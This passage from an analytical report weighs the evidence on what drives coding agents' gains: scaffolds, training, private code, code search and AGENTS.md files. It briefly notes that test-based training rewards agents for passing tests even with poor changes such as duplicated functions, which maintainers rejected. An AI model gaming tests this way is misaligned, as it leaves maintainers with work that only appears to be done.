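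In this experiment, someone else had already found the relevant code, which removes much of what makes a codebase hard to understand. The result suggests that many bug fixes don't require a large context window after a good search. It doesn't show the same for questions about how a whole system is designed, where the answer may depend on dozens of files.

### Training on tasks with automatic tests

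Companies can train models on software tasks through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a codebase many times, and a program runs tests on each result. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, so a company can use as many tasks as it can build with reliable tests.

This kind of training could improve comprehension, because an agent that traces a bug to its real cause will pass the tests more often. But the tests would reward an agent just as much for duplicating an existing function as for reusing it. If training relies mainly on tests, that could help explain why METR's maintainers rejected so many changes that passed.

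A direct way to test the effect of training would be to measure a model in a fixed scaffold, train it on software tasks, and measure it again. AI companies rarely publish before-and-after scores for their leading models. Researchers can run the experiment on open-weight models, but a small open model may not gain as much or as little as a much larger one.

LongCodeBench tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same issues and the same code, without tools. Both models have context windows of 1 million tokens. At a context length of 32,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro fixed 1% of the issues and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 23%. A larger window or a better scaffold can't explain that difference, so it must come from the models themselves.

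Some of the improvement may come from better formatting. LongCodeBench requires the fix as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove and has to match the original code exactly. When Sam-Bodden had a model write patches this way, seven out of nine couldn't be applied. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have found some fixes that it couldn't write as valid patches.

The newer model improved much less at answering questions than at fixing bugs. On the multiple-choice test, it scored 75.2% at 32,000 tokens and 69.8% at 1 million, compared with 67.3% and 66.0% for the older model. Rando and colleagues suggest that developers may be improving models for particular kinds of work. A large gain in fixing bugs is therefore weak evidence of an equally large gain in comprehension.

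Other comparisons suggest that better models drive the improvement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* reports that GPT-4o solved 4.9% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and GPT-5 solved 23.3%, both in the SWE-agent scaffold. But the scores don't show how much of the gain came from training on software tasks, general training in reasoning or other changes.

### Public and private code

Training can also raise scores in a less useful way, by exposing a model to the codebases used in the test. A model trained on thousands of discussions about Django, a popular web framework, starts with some of a maintainer's knowledge, but it won't have that knowledge of a company's private code.

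SWE-bench Pro makes it possible to compare models' performance on public and private code. Its public set has 731 tasks from open-source projects. Its private set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases owned by start-ups, and these codebases are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

| Model | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |

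The models did worse on private code, but the private tasks may be harder. Timing people new to each codebase on both sets of tasks would help settle this, because it would show whether they also need longer for the private ones.

Faulty tasks are another possible explanation for GPT-5's lower score on SWE-bench Pro's private set. OpenAI estimated in 2026 that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and the share could be different in the private set. If no model can solve a broken task, GPT-5 solved about 33% of the working public tasks. At that rate, about 55% of the private tasks would have to be broken to explain the whole drop, which seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of it.

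A more recent test, described in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), uses only private code, which the company licensed from other businesses. One task is to correct a billing system so that each business on a platform charges the right tax, which involves calling an outside tax service. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%.

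The two OpenAI models ran in the same scaffold, Codex, so the newer one's higher score is some evidence that models are improving even on code they haven't seen. The evidence is thin because the benchmark has only ten tasks, each attempted eight times. Specific Labs also has no matching set of public tasks, so the scores can't show how much harder private code is.

### One model in several scaffolds

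Scaffolds are much easier to study than training, and several groups have run the same model in more than one scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares results on SWE-bench Verified. *ContextBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 in five scaffolds on 500 issues from several benchmarks. *SWE-Serve* (2026), which has 53 tasks on software that runs AI models for users, tested the two best models in their makers' own scaffolds. The table shows the gain or loss compared with the same model in mini-SWE-agent.

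| Model | Fuller scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands | +13.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent | +9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent | +4.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | +1.8 |
| GPT-5 | SWE-agent | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | −5.7 |

The benefit of a fuller scaffold seems to shrink as models get stronger, presumably because they can use a plain command line for work that older models needed special tools for. The last two rows are less certain, since one task in SWE-Serve is worth 1.9 points, but they suggest that a company's own scaffold gives its model no large advantage on these tasks.

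*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reported similar results from a larger test of three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share may look small because the three models are close in ability. Although the scaffold explained little overall, one model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two.

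*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also reran models under identical conditions to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the larger of its two sets of tasks, eight of 12 differences between scaffolds were within five points, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were within two points of each other on average. But on a small set of hard tasks, one scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

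Some published gaps between scaffolds are much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) also found substantial differences among seven scaffolds, and the same scaffold performed best with all three models tested.

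These findings are compatible if a poorly suited scaffold can greatly lower a model's score, while a fuller one adds little to a simple scaffold that already works well. A score from an unfamiliar scaffold could therefore badly understate a model's comprehension. CABRA's comparison showed that having no tools lowers scores even more.

### Text search and code indexes

Many scaffolds add specialized tools for finding code, such as an index. Plain text search looks for exact words, while an index can find passages with a similar meaning or store a graph of which parts of the code use which others.

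ContextBench tests how well such methods work. Experienced developers marked the code needed to resolve each issue, and the researchers recorded which code each agent opened. The table shows results for GPT-5 with a plain command line, with a scaffold that retrieves code by similarity (Agentless), and with one that uses a graph of the code (Prometheus).

| Scaffold | Needed lines that the agent opened | Opened lines that were needed | Issues solved |
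|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 61% | 30% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 46% | 32% | 45.2% |
| Prometheus | 58% | 20% | 51.2% |

The plain command line found as much of the needed code as the graph did, with less irrelevant code. Prometheus solved slightly more issues, but a four-point gap on 500 issues could be chance, and the scaffolds also differ in ways other than search. ContextBench also found that agents often opened the right code and then failed to use it in the fix, a problem that better search wouldn't solve.

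Other evidence on search is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists gains of only 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro from adding WarpGrep, a separate agent that does the searching. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) found that retrieving code fragments often misses the files that need editing, and that choosing whole files works better. Sam-Bodden cites the CodeCompass study, which argues that following the structure of the code works better than text retrieval when the request and the relevant code share few words. An index may therefore help most with questions like why a refunded order keeps its invoice number, if the code responsible never mentions refunds.

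### Instruction files and other notes

Many projects now also include an instruction file for agents, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which describes the codebase, its conventions and how to run its tests. If agents mainly lack the knowledge that new employees pick up, as Albanie argued, these files should help.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with and without these files. It used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written instruction files. AI-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while the developers' own files raised the rate on the second set by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but AI-written files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%.

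The agents did read and follow the files. They used the tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the codebase didn't help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps, probably because they could already find it by searching.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of its attempts without notes and 55.6% with the instruction file. GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without notes and 56.9% with the file. The study had only 17 tasks, so it would probably have missed a modest effect. Khatri calculated that it had a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points.

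Khatri also examined attempts that narrowly failed and found that most of the failures came from poor design choices or bugs, rather than missing facts about the project. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a failure and then tried again. A general description of the project wouldn't have prevented this.

Notes may still save time. One project's file included a warning that its full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With this file, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. The result covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment.

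Both studies judged success by automated tests, which miss much of what instruction files are for. A file might tell an agent to reuse an existing function or follow the project's style, which a maintainer would care about even if the tests didn't check it. Gloaguen and colleagues also used a model to rewrite their 138 task descriptions with precise specifications, which may have left less for the instruction files to add.

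The content of the notes matters too. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) found that most of the five agents it tested did better with summaries already known to be relevant to the task, but in practice someone would have to pick those summaries out. Summaries also leave out a lot. Sam-Bodden gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 45 questions about how 15 pieces of code behave. It answered 27 correctly from the code but only four from a short summary, whether a leading model or a small one wrote it.

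### Meta's notes on its data pipelines

Notes should help most with companies' private code, because models can't have learned it in training. In April 2026, Meta described using more than 50 specialised agents to read a data-processing system of over 4,100 files and write 59 guides to it. Each guide is 25 to 35 lines long and lists useful commands, the most important files and any pitfalls.

A newcomer would learn about some of the traps by making mistakes. For example, two configuration modes use different names for the same field, and mixing up the names produces wrong output without an error. Some values marked "deprecated" must stay in the code because stored data depends on them.

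Meta reports that agents with the guides used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens in preliminary tests on six tasks. It also says that getting guidance on complex work used to take about two days of research and talking to engineers, and now takes about 30 minutes. This is one of the few claims that include a human time for learning about a codebase. But the figures are Meta's own, and it doesn't explain how it measured the two days or give success rates with and without the guides. At least one figure is wrong. Meta says all 59 guides together fill less than 0.1% of a modern context window, but at the 1,000 tokens it gives for each, they would fill about 6% of a million-token window.

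Meta argues that earlier research found instruction files harmful because it tested famous projects that models already knew. This overstates the findings of Gloaguen and colleagues, who found no significant effect and also tested lesser-known projects. Meta could still be right about private code, which neither study covered.

It is also unclear how much of this knowledge was missing from the code. Meta says it had existed only in engineers' heads, but its agents wrote the guides by reading the files and their comments. If the knowledge was already there, the guides mostly save later agents from working it out again. Meta's account therefore doesn't test Albanie's prediction, which was about knowledge kept outside the code.

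### Ranking the factors by strength of evidence

The best-supported claim is that a model needs tools to work on a large codebase. CABRA showed this for editing, and Scale AI showed it for comprehension when it stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from running commands. But basic tools can't explain most of the recent progress, because the agents of early 2025 already had them.

Changes in the models best explain that progress, since scores have risen a great deal even when the scaffold stayed the same. Training is probably a large part of this, but the evidence for reinforcement learning on software tasks specifically is only indirect. It is also unclear how much the gains on public benchmarks carry over to private code.

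Fairly strong evidence suggests that choosing among good scaffolds now makes only a small difference for the strongest models. The evidence on context length is weaker. Filling a context window often seems to lower accuracy, but none of these experiments measures what the same agent gains from a larger window.

The evidence that written notes help is the weakest. The controlled studies found no clear effect on success, and Meta's figures cover only six tasks. A useful next experiment would compare agents working on the same private codebase with and without its maintainers' notes, and have those maintainers judge the results.
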